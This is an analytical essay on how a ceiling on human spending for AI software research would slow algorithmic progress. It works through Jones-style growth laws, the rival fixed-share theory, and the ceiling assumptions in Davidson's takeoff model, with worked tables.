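# Limits on human investment in software research and what they mean for AI progress before and during an intelligence explosion

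## What is the limit on human investment in software research?

AI improves partly because developers use more computing hardware and partly because researchers find better ways to use it. This second source of improvement, software progress, has so far depended on research effort that grows much faster than the world economy. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), assumes that human work on AI software will grow about 25% a year once the relevant actors recognize how valuable AI is, in a world economy that otherwise grows about 3% a year.

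Those two growth rates cannot both continue indefinitely. The share of world output spent on the research grows at the difference between them, 22% a year, so it doubles roughly every three years. If the research starts at $10 billion a year in a $100 trillion economy, or 0.01% of output, it would take up 1% of world output after 21 years and all of it after 42. The share has to level off well before then, after which research spending can grow only as fast as output. The ceiling is the highest share of world output that goes to human software research.

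The percentages above and below are continuous growth rates. A quantity growing at a continuous rate g multiplies by e^(gt) over t years, where e is about 2.718, like a deposit that earns interest at every instant instead of once a year. A continuous rate of 25% amounts to 28.4% growth over a year, and 3% amounts to 3.05%. The difference is trivial at the rates economies grow but large in AI, where a quantity that triples every year (200% annual growth) has a continuous rate of 110%. Continuous rates simplify the arithmetic. They add when two quantities are multiplied and subtract when one quantity is divided by another, and the doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by the rate.

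### An older problem in growth economics

Economists first encountered this arithmetic when studying the growth of whole countries. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) argues that the United States had not settled into its long-run growth path, even though income per person had grown at a steady 1.8% a year for 125 years. Between 1950 and 1993, the share of American workers who were scientists and engineers in research and development tripled to just over 0.75%, and people also spent longer in education. In the paper's model, income depends on the stock of ideas, and ideas come from researchers. Each rise in the research share increases growth temporarily, and a long enough series of rises is hard to distinguish from steady growth.

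But the research share of the workforce "must level off", as Jones put it, and so must the time people spend in school. Growth then gradually falls to the rate that population growth alone can support. By his accounting, more than 80% of US growth over the period came from these temporary increases, and the rest came from population growth. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) put the temporary part at more than three-quarters of growth since 1950. It added that the rise of China and India might allow a few more decades of rapid growth in the number of researchers worldwide and, more speculatively, that machines able to replace workers could raise growth.

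Davidson argues that the world will probably develop AGI (AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional) by 2060, because weaker systems would speed up the research that leads to it. In a footnote, he applies Jones's reasoning to AI and says that progress in hardware and software research will slow when its share of GDP "stops increasing as it must do eventually". The American research share took four decades to triple, whereas the share going to AI software research, growing at 22% a year, would triple in five years and so would reach any limit much sooner.

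### What software is, and what goes into it

AI software consists of the algorithms and methods that developers use to train and run AI. Researchers measure its quality by how much a given amount of computation achieves, so software has doubled when the same result takes half the computation. Algorithmic progress is improvement in this measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency similarly, as the inverse of the training computation that a given level of capability requires. One of its examples is the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut this time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is between nine and ten doublings, or one about every nine months.

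Effective compute is the quality of software multiplied by the amount of physical computation. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, one unit of computation does the work of ten. A developer who also buys ten times as much computation then has a hundred times the effective compute.

Measuring all software advances with a single number hides some differences between them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a new method may let an AI system do something no earlier system could, and that it is unclear how to weigh this against a simple cost saving. Some algorithms also help mainly at very large scale. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a leap in such algorithms would bring only limited gains until developers had enough computation to exploit it. Most analyses still use a single number, for lack of a better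 measure.

Research uses people, experiment compute and AI labour to produce better software. People decide what to try, write code and interpret results. Experiment compute is the computation they use to test their ideas, as opposed to computation for final training runs or serving customers. AI labour is research work that AI systems do, and running those systems takes additional computation.

Until recently, AI did little of the work in software research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes people at the company writing code and documents on laptops from 2021 to 2023. By 2025 and 2026, coding agents were writing and editing entire files. Chan and colleagues cite company figures showing that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

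Human research input is the work people do on AI software, measured either in researcher-years or in what employers pay for it. It excludes work done by AI.

### Money, people and computation

Several things could slow the growth of research effort, and they are easy to confuse because money buys all the inputs.

One such limit is how much societies are willing to pay, which can change. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that the point at which more spending on AI infrastructure stops being viable depends on what AI earns, so a more profitable industry raises the limit. Spending could also stop early. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), investments of hundreds of billions of dollars are a bet on uncertain returns, and companies may cut back sharply if the revenue fails to appear. Both works refer mainly to spending on chips and data centres rather than salaries, so they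 support the general idea of a spending limit but don't show where it lies for human research.

The number of able people is a separate limit. When employers bid for a fixed group of researchers, they raise pay without increasing the amount of research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, growth in research effort equals growth in spending minus growth in the price of the inputs. If spending on researchers grows 25% a year while their pay grows 10%, human research input grows only 15%.

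A young field can recruit from neighbouring fields for a long time. Jones's later review, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), suggests there may also be a large reserve of talent that the world has so far missed, in China and India and among women whom barriers kept out of invention. Jones is more doubtful about education as a lasting remedy, because twenty years of schooling make a researcher more productive by a constant amount, and the next generation gets only the same amount from the same schooling. In the very long run, the number of researchers can grow no faster than the population.

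Once research spending reaches the ceiling, it grows only as fast as output, for example at 3% a year. Part of that growth comes from rising income per person. If researchers' pay rises at the same rate as everyone else's, the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population. Human research input therefore slows down even more when measured in researcher-years than when measured in spending.

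Available computation is the remaining limit, and it can constrain progress even when there is no shortage of researchers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. The model forecasts AI's "time horizon", the length of software task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. Halving the growth rate of computation in this model also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in computation slows from about 2028, the model forecasts that AI will reach month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the existing trend implies.

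A ceiling on human research would not change that forecast, because it doesn't include human labour as an input. An appendix adds labour as a second input alongside computation. The original result still holds if the two slow at similar rates, which Whitfill and colleagues think is plausible because the same investment drives both. That seems right for a general collapse in funding, but it is less obvious for a ceiling on human research, because a company that has hired everyone worth hiring can keep buying chips.

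"Human investment" covers the money societies will spend on researchers and the supply of people able to do the work. It excludes computing power, whether used to run experiments or AI systems that do research.

### Substitutes and complements

How much a shortage of people matters depends on what can replace them. Petrol and electric cars are substitutes, because a taxi firm can swap one for the other and carry as many passengers as before. Cars and drivers are complements, so a firm with ten drivers on shift gains nothing from an eleventh car. But a self-driving car substitutes for the driver, which lets the firm grow until it runs short of cars.

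The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage by which a cost-conscious firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a lack of the other. Below 1, the scarcer input holds back the whole. A standard formula for output Y from two equally important inputs, X and Z, is

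Y = (½X^ρ + ½Z^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). Scott Alexander, who explained Davidson's report for general readers on the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2023, describes ρ as the degree to which a few tasks hold up a process. The report's value is −0.5, which makes the elasticity two-thirds. Start with one unit of each input, so that output is 1, and let X grow without limit while Z stays put. The X term shrinks towards zero and output climbs towards 4, but never past it. If X is AI labour and Z is work that only people can do, a fourfold gain is the most that any number of AI systems can bring, unless they learn to do some of the human work as well.

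Experiment compute might also make up for a shortage of researchers, but the evidence is limited. Cunningham and colleagues say that an attempt to estimate how well the two substitute for each other, using changes in their relative prices, was inconclusive.

### Before and after AI can do the research

Takeoff is the transition from AI that can do a modest part of human cognitive work to AI that can do all of it and more. Davidson measures it from the point when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it can do 100%. The median takeoff in his simulations lasts about three years. A takeoff can be continuous and still be very fast. Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

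An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself. Under the definition Chan and colleagues use, advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less. A software intelligence explosion does this through better software alone, with human labour and hardware held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the milder case in which progress speeds up without any growth in people or computation from outside.

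The definition of a software intelligence explosion assumes no growth in human labour, which is a stricter condition than any ceiling on human investment would impose. The ceiling therefore cannot stop an explosion that meets the definition, but it could delay the start by slowing progress while people are doing most of the research. This would happen if investment reached the ceiling before AI could take over the research. As of September 2026, AI had not fully taken over. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues found that its contribution was rising but still below what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

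The ceiling may not matter once AI can do the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth for AI labour, since each gain lets the same chips run more AI researchers. This growth could replace the human growth that the ceiling cuts off. However, the analogy holds only to the extent that AI can do the work, and in the paper's model growth slows wherever humans remain the limiting factor. Even a small set of essential tasks that AI could not do would make the number of human researchers matter again.

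## How would a ceiling on research spending slow algorithmic progress?

If research spending stopped outgrowing the economy, researchers would still improve AI software every year, but whether progress would slow depends on how much harder each advance is than the one before. Most economic models of AI progress use a growth law from Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) to work out the effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calls laws of this type the canonical choice in the field.

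### From research effort to better software

Let A stand for the level of software and S for the research input each year, measured here as spending after inflation. In Jones's law, software improves at the rate

dA/dt = S × A^φ,

where dA/dt is the improvement per year, in units that make any constant equal to 1. The number φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new research. If φ is zero, a given amount of research adds the same absolute improvement however good the software already is. A positive φ means that earlier discoveries help researchers make new ones. A negative φ means that researchers have used up the easy ideas and the remaining ones take more work.

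What matters for AI is percentage growth, so divide both sides by A:

growth rate of software = S × A^(φ−1).

When φ is below 1, the exponent is negative, and the growth rate falls as software improves unless research input rises. If φ is 0.2, for example, each dollar of research achieves 15% more in absolute terms once software has doubled, because 2^0.2 is 1.15. But the next doubling is twice as large in absolute terms, so it takes 74% more research than the last one. Economists call models with φ below 1 semi-endogenous because research drives growth inside the model, but steady growth requires research input to keep rising, and factors outside the model limit that rise.

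To find the level of software, put everything about software on one side:

A^(−φ) dA = S dt.

Adding up the right-hand side over time gives K, the cumulative input, which is all research spending to date. Adding up the left-hand side gives A^(1−φ)/(1−φ). Leaving aside whatever software existed before the research began, the result is

A = (K/r)^r, with r = 1/(1 − φ).

The exponent r measures the returns to software research. Each time cumulative input doubles, software doubles r times. φ = 0.2 corresponds to r = 1.25, the central guess in the long version of Davidson's study, *Takeoff speeds report*, with a range from 0.8 to 5.

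Software therefore grows r times as fast as cumulative input. Cumulative input grows at the rate S/K, which is this year's research (S) divided by all research so far (K). If S has grown at a steady rate for a long time, K grows at that same rate. With research spending rising 25% a year and r = 1.25, software grows 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years.

The law as stated so far assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the year's progress. In practice, researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. Economists model this parallelisation penalty by replacing S with S^λ, where λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the year's progress by only 41%. In the long run, software then grows at r × λ times the growth rate of annual input.

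The product r × λ can be estimated from historical data on inputs and progress, but r and λ can't be estimated separately. *Takeoff speeds report* points out that anyone who assumes a larger penalty must also assume a higher r for the model to fit the past. The penalty therefore doesn't change the speed of progress when research grows steadily, but it does affect how quickly progress responds when that growth changes, as it does at a ceiling. The calculations below leave out the penalty (λ = 1) unless otherwise noted.

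### How long can research outgrow the economy?

After T years, research spending is S × e^(gS·T), where gS is its growth rate. If the ceiling is a share c of world output Y, and output grows at the rate gY, the most the world will spend by then is c × Y × e^(gY·T). Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the time until spending reaches the ceiling:

T = ln(cY/S) / (gS − gY).

Suppose the world spends $20 billion a year on human research into AI software, output is $100 trillion a year, and this spending cannot exceed 1% of output. Spending can then grow 50-fold relative to output before it reaches the ceiling. If spending grows 25% a year and output grows 3%, that takes about 18 years (ln 50 ÷ 0.22). The economy would by then be 70% larger, so research spending at the ceiling would be about $1.7 trillion a year.

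The date depends on the logarithm of the ceiling, so large disagreements about the ceiling shift it rather little. Doubling the ceiling to 2% of output adds 3.2 years, and raising it to 10% adds 10.5. If today's spending were $40 billion, twice the assumed figure, the date would come 3.2 years sooner. The growth rate of research makes more difference. Davidson would be surprised by a rate below 15% or above 40%. At 15% the ceiling is 33 years away, and at 40% it is 11 years away.

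### The slowdown after the ceiling

Suppose spending has grown 25% a year for a long time when it reaches the ceiling. Cumulative input is then S/0.25, or four years' worth of spending at the current level. From that moment spending grows 3% a year. If S₀ is annual spending on reaching the ceiling, cumulative input t years later is

K = S₀ × [4 + (e^(0.03t) − 1)/0.03],

and its growth rate is S₀ × e^(0.03t) divided by K. The table applies r = 1.25 to this path. The last two columns compare the level of software with the level it would have reached if spending had gone on growing 25% a year.

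| Years after the ceiling | Growth of cumulative input | Growth of software | Doubling time at that rate | Software (ceiling year = 1) | Software with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 31% | 2.2 years | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 12.4% | 15.5% | 4.5 years | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 8.6% | 10.8% | 6.4 years | 5.5 | 23 |
| 20 | 5.8% | 7.3% | 9.6 years | 13 | 520 |
| Eventually | 3% | 3.75% | 18.5 years | – | – |

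The slowdown is gradual because spending never falls. In the first year after spending reaches the ceiling, researchers do slightly more work than the year before and add it to a stock of past research that holds only four years' worth, so the stock still grows by more than a fifth. It takes time for the stock to become large relative to each new year's work.

The delay is therefore small at first. Improvement that would have taken one year without a ceiling takes a little over 13 months with one. Five years' worth of improvement takes almost nine years, and ten years' worth takes 28. A ceiling that arrived a year or two before an important threshold in AI would hardly delay it, but one that arrived a decade before could delay it by many years.

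In his review of growth theory, Jones gives a formula for the half-life of such a slowdown, the time until growth has fallen halfway to its final rate. In the notation used here, with g₀ for the growth rate of cumulative input when spending reaches the ceiling, it comes to

half-life = ln(1 + gY/g₀) / gY.

If the growth rate of cumulative input falls from 25% to 3%, the half-life is 3.8 years. The second half of the fall takes much longer, and after 20 years the rate is still almost twice its eventual level. Jones's own examples are for whole economies, where growth changes more slowly. With a value of φ that fits American productivity, an economy growing at 2% takes 14 years to get halfway to a long-run rate of 1%.

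When output grows slowly, the half-life of the slowdown is close to 1/g₀, so the slowdown is more abrupt if research was growing faster beforehand. If research spending had been doubling every year, past research would amount to less than a year and a half of spending at the current rate, and half the slowdown would come within 17 months. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the transition in their forecasts of AI progress because experiment compute, the only research input in their model, has grown so fast that they put the half-life at months.

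The parallelisation penalty has the opposite effect, making software growth fall more slowly. With λ = 0.5, and r raised to 2.5 so that the model still fits the same history, growth falls through the same rates as in the table but takes twice as long to reach each one, so it reaches 15.5% after ten years instead of five. The penalty had limited how much the earlier boom in spending sped up research, so research slows less when the boom ends.

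Accumulated research also delays the speedup in progress when research spending starts to grow faster. *Takeoff speeds report* considers a jump in the growth of spending on chip research from about 5% a year to 17%, and finds that chips would take more than ten years to reach the correspondingly faster rate of improvement.

Falling research effort would limit progress much more severely than slowly growing effort. Jones finds that if the population shrinks while the share of researchers stays fixed, the stock of ideas approaches a finite limit. If spending on software research fell 1% a year after reaching the ceiling, all future research would add up to 100 years of spending at the ceiling level, on top of the four years' worth already done. With r = 1.25, software could then improve at most about 59-fold. If spending stayed level or grew slowly, software could keep improving without limit,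 but each doubling would take longer than the last.

### Which numbers matter most?

Economic growth and the returns to research are both uncertain. The next table shows how long software takes to double across a roughly sixfold range of each.

| Returns to research (r) | Output growth | At the ceiling | After 10 years | After 20 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3% | 3.5 years | 10.1 years | 14.9 years | 29 years |
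| 1.25 | 3% | 2.2 years | 6.4 years | 9.6 years | 18.5 years |
| 5 | 3% | 0.6 years | 1.6 years | 2.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 1.25 | 1% | 2.2 years | 7.3 years | 11.9 years | 55 years |
| 1.25 | 6% | 2.2 years | 5.4 years | 7.1 years | 9.2 years |

In the very long run, software grows at r × gY, so the returns to research (r) and output growth (gY) matter equally. Over the first decade or two, r matters far more. Ten years after spending reaches the ceiling, raising r from 0.8 to 5 cuts software's doubling time from ten years to under two, while raising output growth from 1% to 6% cuts it only from 7.3 years to 5.4. This is because r multiplies the growth rate from the start, whereas output growth acts only through annual spending, which takes time to build up. Over those ten years, spending rises by 11% if output grows 1% a year and by 82% if it grows 6%. Higher spending also enlarges the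 stock of past research, which offsets part of its effect on growth.

How good software will be ten years after the ceiling depends mostly on r, but r has no effect on the delay that the ceiling causes. Software depends only on cumulative input, so the capped path reaches a given level of software once it has accumulated the same input that the uncapped path needed. Progress that would take ten years without the ceiling takes 28 years with it, whether r is 0.8 or 5. The delay does depend on output growth. The same progress takes 37 years if output grows 1% a year and 22 years if it grows 6%.

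The 1% row also roughly describes the case where researchers' pay keeps up with everyone else's and their number grows only as fast as the population.

### The rival theory: a constant share is enough

All of this depends on φ being below 1. The growth models that Paul Romer and others developed around 1990 set φ to 1. Software would then improve by S × A a year, so its growth rate would be S. Constant percentage growth requires larger absolute improvements each year, but each discovery would make later research more productive by exactly enough to offset this. A constant research effort would therefore sustain constant growth forever. Economists call these models fully endogenous because nothing outside the model has to keep growing.

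Cunningham and colleagues describe φ = 1 as a knife-edge. With constant research input, growth fades if φ is just below 1 and speeds up if it is just above. That alone doesn't make the value wrong, but a theory that requires it needs a reason why φ would be exactly 1.

The original version of the theory also wrongly predicted that growth would accelerate as research effort grew, since it held that constant effort gives constant growth. The number of American scientists and engineers in research had risen more than fivefold since the early 1950s, but productivity growth had not increased. This evidence led Jones to propose φ below 1.

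Other economists kept φ = 1 and changed something else. *Growth Without Scale Effects*, a paper by Alwyn Young, supplied the main idea. A larger economy supports more kinds of products, and research aimed at improving them has to cover them all. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, write the resulting law in a form equivalent to

growth rate = δ × (S/Q)^σ,

where Q is the variety of products and δ and σ are positive constants. Variety grows in line with population or output. If it follows output, S/Q is proportional to the share of output that goes to research, and a constant share is enough to keep growth constant.

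A ceiling holds research spending at a constant share of the economy. Under this second version of the theory, progress speeds up while the share is rising and then continues at the rate it has reached. If software were growing 31% a year when spending reached the ceiling, it would still be growing 31% a year a decade later, compared with 10.8% under the semi-endogenous law. Under Romer's original version, growth would rise to 42% a year after ten years, because spending would still grow with the economy.

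The theories also disagree about the effect of a higher ceiling. Jones (1998) explains in *Growth* that a larger scale generally raises either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level. In the semi-endogenous model with r = 1.25, raising the ceiling from 1% of output to 2% would eventually make software 2.4 times as good as it would otherwise be, but would not permanently change how fast it improves. In the rival theory, the higher ceiling would make software improve faster forever.

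### What the record of whole economies suggests

Both theories predict steady productivity growth when research input grows steadily and its share of output stays fixed, so the theories can be tested against each other only when one of these conditions changes. In American data, Ha and Howitt found that the growth rate of the research workforce fell by more than two-thirds between 1953 and 2000, while research spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP in every year from 1957. The semi-endogenous theory predicts that productivity growth should eventually have fallen too, but productivity growth showed no overall trend, as the fixed-share theory predicts.

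Ha and Howitt also checked whether the quantities that each theory links stayed close together over time. Research spending and GDP did, but research input and productivity, which the semi-endogenous law links, showed no reliable relationship. When they used both theories to forecast productivity from earlier data, the semi-endogenous theory did worse because it kept predicting a slowdown that didn't happen.

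This is serious evidence against the view that a ceiling slows progress, but it has weaknesses. Ha and Howitt concede that half a century might be too short for the long-run relationships to appear, and that failing to detect a relationship does not prove there is none. Slow adjustment can only partly explain such a failure, because Jones's half-life for the American economy is about 14 years. The result also depends on what counts as research. Leaving out defence and space spending, which boomed in the 1950s and 1960s, would give the research share a substantial upward trend, so steady growth would fit the fixed-share theory less well.

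Later evidence is more favorable to the semi-endogenous law. Jones notes that American productivity growth has slowed since about 2003, soon after Ha and Howitt's data end. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites studies from 2017 and 2022 that found the semi-endogenous model fits recent data on output, productivity and research better than its rivals. The paper adds that the model also accounts for the acceleration of growth in pre-industrial times, when better technology allowed larger populations, which produced more ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu still say that good evidence for choosing between growth theories is hard to obtain.

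### Would AI software follow the same rule?

The semi-endogenous law seems the better guide for AI software. The fixed-share theory depends on a growing economy spreading its research over more and more products. That is plausible for a whole economy, but less plausible for the efficiency of AI training, where one better method can serve many products at once. Studies of individual technologies, which exclude most of this spreading, have also generally found that improvements get harder to make.

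AI's own record is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Whitfill and colleagues report that OpenAI's computation for research and training grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025, while AI's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If growth in software depended on the amount or share of research rather than on how fast research grew, progress should have accelerated during such a rapid expansion. But the time horizon also reflects larger training runs, and Whitfill and colleagues assume the two steady trends in their model rather than using them to test it. The fixed-share theory could also fit these trends if the variety of AI products grew as fast as the research did, leaving the effort per product unchanged.

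The clearest test would be to track a line of AI research whose staff and computation stayed level for several years. Under the semi-endogenous law with r = 1.25, each doubling of efficiency would take 1.74 times as long as the one before. The doublings would come at equal intervals under Romer's original theory, and also under the fixed-share version if the number of products the research had to cover stayed the same. A second test would compare fields whose research grew at different rates, to see whether progress follows the growth of research or its share.

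Both tests need yearly figures for research input and efficiency in the same line of work, and few such figures exist. Cunningham and colleagues found no series for total research spending at AI companies. The headcounts they found don't separate researchers from other staff, and the estimates of training computation for models since 2024 are uncertain. New data will be harder to interpret even if companies publish them, because a team whose headcount stays the same may now be getting more research done each year with the help of AI. Data from before AI took on much of the work are therefore the best evidence on the effect of human effort alone.

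## What do models of AI takeoff assume about the ceiling?

The growth law links research to better software but doesn't specify how much research people will do, so a model of AI takeoff also needs an assumption about that. The Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson published with his 2023 study, makes human research grow at fixed rates and caps several kinds of spending at a set share of world output. *GATE* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, calculates how much research would be worth paying for instead of using fixed growth rates. Forecasts about a single AI company tend to take its number of researchers as given.

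### One step of the Full Takeoff Model

The model splits the future into short time steps and repeats the same calculation in each. It first calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying the money spent on it, the computation a dollar buys, and the quality of the software. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do. In Davidson's best guess, AI trained with 2020 algorithms can do 20% of cognitive tasks after a run of 10^32 operations and all of them after a run of 10^36. Better algorithms reduce both numbers. Companies also need enough chips to run AI in place of the people who did the tasks, but in his simulations they usually have enough.

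AI then works alongside people. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions (formulas that calculate output from inputs), one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines human labour, AI labour and capital such as machines, except that in software research, compute for experiments replaces capital. Extra amounts of one input only partly make up for a shortage of another.

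Each step's research adds to cumulative research input, which the growth law converts into better software and chips. In Davidson's model, returns are much higher for chips than for software, and each doubling of cumulative hardware research doubles the computation per dollar about five times. The production of goods and services determines GDP, part of which pays for new machines, more chips and a bigger training run. The next step starts from that bigger run, so AI can do more tasks and research speeds up again.

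The amount of human work on AI software mostly grows outside this loop, at a rate Davidson chose beforehand, regardless of how much AI earns or how fast the economy grows. AI can still multiply what that work achieves. If people double their input and AI doubles what each unit of it accomplishes, total research input rises fourfold. Only an event Davidson calls "wake-up" changes the growth rate of human work.

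### Wake-up

Wake-up is when companies, investors and governments recognize how much advanced AI could be worth. Davidson reasons that AI that could take over 20% of cognitive tasks would add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, while investment in AI was in the tens of billions when he wrote. He expects people to notice this gap well before AI gets that far, and his best guess is that wake-up happens when AI can take over 6% of tasks.

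At wake-up, growth in human work on software rises from about 20% a year to 25%, and growth in hardware research rises from about 4% to 17%. Developers also start using a larger share of the world's AI chips for the largest training run. Davidson says this share triples every year, but his growth rate of 72% amounts to doubling.

Wake-up therefore increases software research much less than hardware research. After five years, annual software research is 28% higher than it would have been at the old growth rate, and annual hardware research is 92% higher. Davidson chose a higher rate for software because the field was smaller than chip research and already growing faster.

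*Takeoff speeds report* raises the possibility that hardware research spending would jump once, soon after wake-up, and then grow from the higher level, rather than only growing steadily. The model leaves out this jump, which would bring faster progress sooner. Software research spending could jump too, and would then reach any ceiling earlier.

### Where spending stops

Davidson sets limits on several kinds of AI spending:

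| What the ceiling limits | Level | Davidson's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on computation worldwide | 10% of world output | Wages take about 60% of output, and chips could earn a similar share if AI did the work of human brains. He lowers this because running AI has other costs and may pay less than human work does. |
| The largest training run | About 1% of world output | A single run could use about a tenth of the world's computation, for example 30% of it for four months. |
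| Hardware research | 1% or 3% of world output | Research should keep pace with the sales of the chip industry. |
| Running AI systems that do software research | About 20% of the world's computation | Companies would pay a lot for AI that speeds up their research. |

Davidson's summary puts the ceiling on hardware research spending at 1% of world output, while *Takeoff speeds report* puts it at 3%. The report starts from annual chip sales of about $550 billion and research spending of about $70 billion. It gives the ratio of sales to research as six, although it is closer to eight. If sales grew to $30 trillion, a ratio of six would imply $5 trillion of research. Davidson halves this to $2.5 trillion, or 3% of world output, because the world spends only about $2 trillion on all research and development.

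But sales of $30 trillion would be about 30% of world output, three times his ceiling on computation. With sales of $10 trillion, the same steps give about $0.8 trillion of research, which matches the 1% in the summary. The 3% is probably left over from an earlier draft with a higher ceiling on chips. At 17% growth a year, hardware research would take about 15 years to reach the lower limit and 21 to reach the higher one.

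Davidson's summary gives no limit for human software research. *Takeoff speeds report* gives a point when growth will top out for chips and for hardware research, but its section on software investment gives only a growth rate of 25%, with no stopping point. The instructions for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the program that runs the simulations, don't give a value either and tell users to set the parameters in a separate spreadsheet.

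One of Davidson's rough calculations suggests how much growth he had in mind. To estimate how fast AI could improve software after AGI, he assumes that cumulative research will have grown 100-fold by then, for example by 23% a year for 20 years. He puts the number of good software researchers at about 20,000. If their number grew as much, there would be two million. That is possible, but it is a strong assumption, and he states no limit on such growth.

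### What human investment achieves alone

Davidson first estimates how long takeoff would last if AI did none of the research. Getting through takeoff requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, or four tenfold increases. One comes from putting a larger share of the world's chips into the largest training run. The other three have to come from better software, better chips and more chips, which together raise effective compute about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, the three increases take 7.5 years, which Davidson rounds to eight.

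Better software provides about a third of this growth, so a ceiling on software research can slow takeoff only to a limited extent. If human research spending reached its ceiling on the day takeoff began, takeoff would last 8.8 years instead of 7.5. This assumes that software progress then slows as calculated in the previous section, while chips improve and multiply as before. If spending had reached the ceiling ten years earlier, takeoff would begin about two years later and last about ten years. Even if software stopped improving on the day takeoff began, takeoff would last only a little over 11 years.

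These figures come from a toy model. The Full Takeoff Model includes more frictions, such as the parallelisation penalty and the time manufacturers need to put new chip designs into production. In that model, takeoff takes about 12 years with human investment alone, and about five years when AI also does research and helps grow the economy.

The three-year median mentioned earlier, which comes from 10,000 simulations, is lower still for two reasons. The simulations exclude combinations of assumptions under which AI could already automate a noticeable part of the economy, and excluding them tends to shorten the distance from 20% to 100%. In many simulations, AI research is also easier to automate than other work. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a slightly longer median of 3.6 years from another set of runs.

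### Why the ceiling ranks low, and when it would matter

Davidson's list of the seven parameters that matter most for the length of takeoff includes neither the ceiling on human research nor its growth rate. The first four are, in order, the amount of computation needed to train AGI, the distance between 20% and 100% automation, the parallelisation penalty, and the returns to software research. The other three are how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how strongly the remaining human tasks hold research back, and how far AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer.

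This is partly because takeoff is short and AI does much of the work during it. Over five years, growth of 25% a year raises annual human input 3.5-fold, compared with 1.2-fold if it grows only as fast as the economy. Losing that extra growth matters, but AI adds far more. In the median simulation results, software's doubling time falls from 2.9 years at a decade before full automation to 2.4 years at five years before, 1.2 years at two years before, and 0.2 years (ten weeks) at one year before. Steady growth in human research would have kept the doubling time near 2.2 years throughout, so the late acceleration must come from AI.

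*Takeoff speeds report* estimates that AI's effect on software becomes significant compared with the effect of rising human investment once AI has automated about a quarter of cognitive tasks. Bottlenecks would push that point somewhat later. A ceiling on human research therefore slows progress mostly before takeoff or early in it, but the ranking measures only how long takeoff lasts.

Davidson's method of testing parameters also hides the effect of ceilings. He moves each parameter between a cautious and an aggressive value while holding the others at his best guess. In most of his simulations, AGI arrives before spending on chips or on the largest training run reaches its limit, so raising the limit or lowering it slightly changes nothing. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a critique of Davidson's study, argues more generally that this kind of test can mislead when a parameter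 matters more at some values of the others, and recommends averaging over many combinations instead.

Testing one ceiling at a time is also unrealistic. A society that has stopped paying for more researchers may well have stopped paying for more chips. Davidson's simulations do link the growth rates of different kinds of AI spending, because he expects them to grow quickly together, and the same reasoning applies to their ceilings.

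A ceiling on human research would matter more if AGI were far off. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can automate nearly all cognitive work in 2044. Suppose spending on human software research was $20 billion in 2022 and grew 20% a year until a wake-up in 2036, then 25% a year, while the world economy started at $100 trillion and grew 3% a year. Spending would pass 1% of world output in 2043, too late for a ceiling at that level to make much difference. It would reach a ceiling of 0.1% in 2031, 13 years before near-full automation.

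The starting figure matters as much as the ceiling. *Takeoff speeds report* puts annual spending on AI software workers at $10–20 billion in one place and $10–100 billion in another. If spending started at $100 billion, it would reach 1% of output in the mid-2030s.

Those dates were reasonable guesses in 2023 but now look late. The share of Anthropic's research work that AI was doing by August 2026, mentioned earlier, doesn't cover all cognitive tasks, but it is hard to reconcile with a wake-up in 2036. Earlier dates leave human research less time to reach a ceiling, though it could still reach one if it has grown much faster than Davidson assumed.

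### Are the investment rules arbitrary?

Davidson's model has no account of why anyone invests. He acknowledges this, writing that the model makes "hacky assumptions" about how investment changes before and after wake-up. In the model, human software research grows 25% a year whether it earns a thousandfold return or none. If competition forced AI companies to pass nearly all the benefits on to their customers, they might fail to raise the money for that growth. They might instead try to triple their research staff in a year if each new algorithm were worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The model would produce the same path of human research in both cases, as long as wake-up came at the same time.

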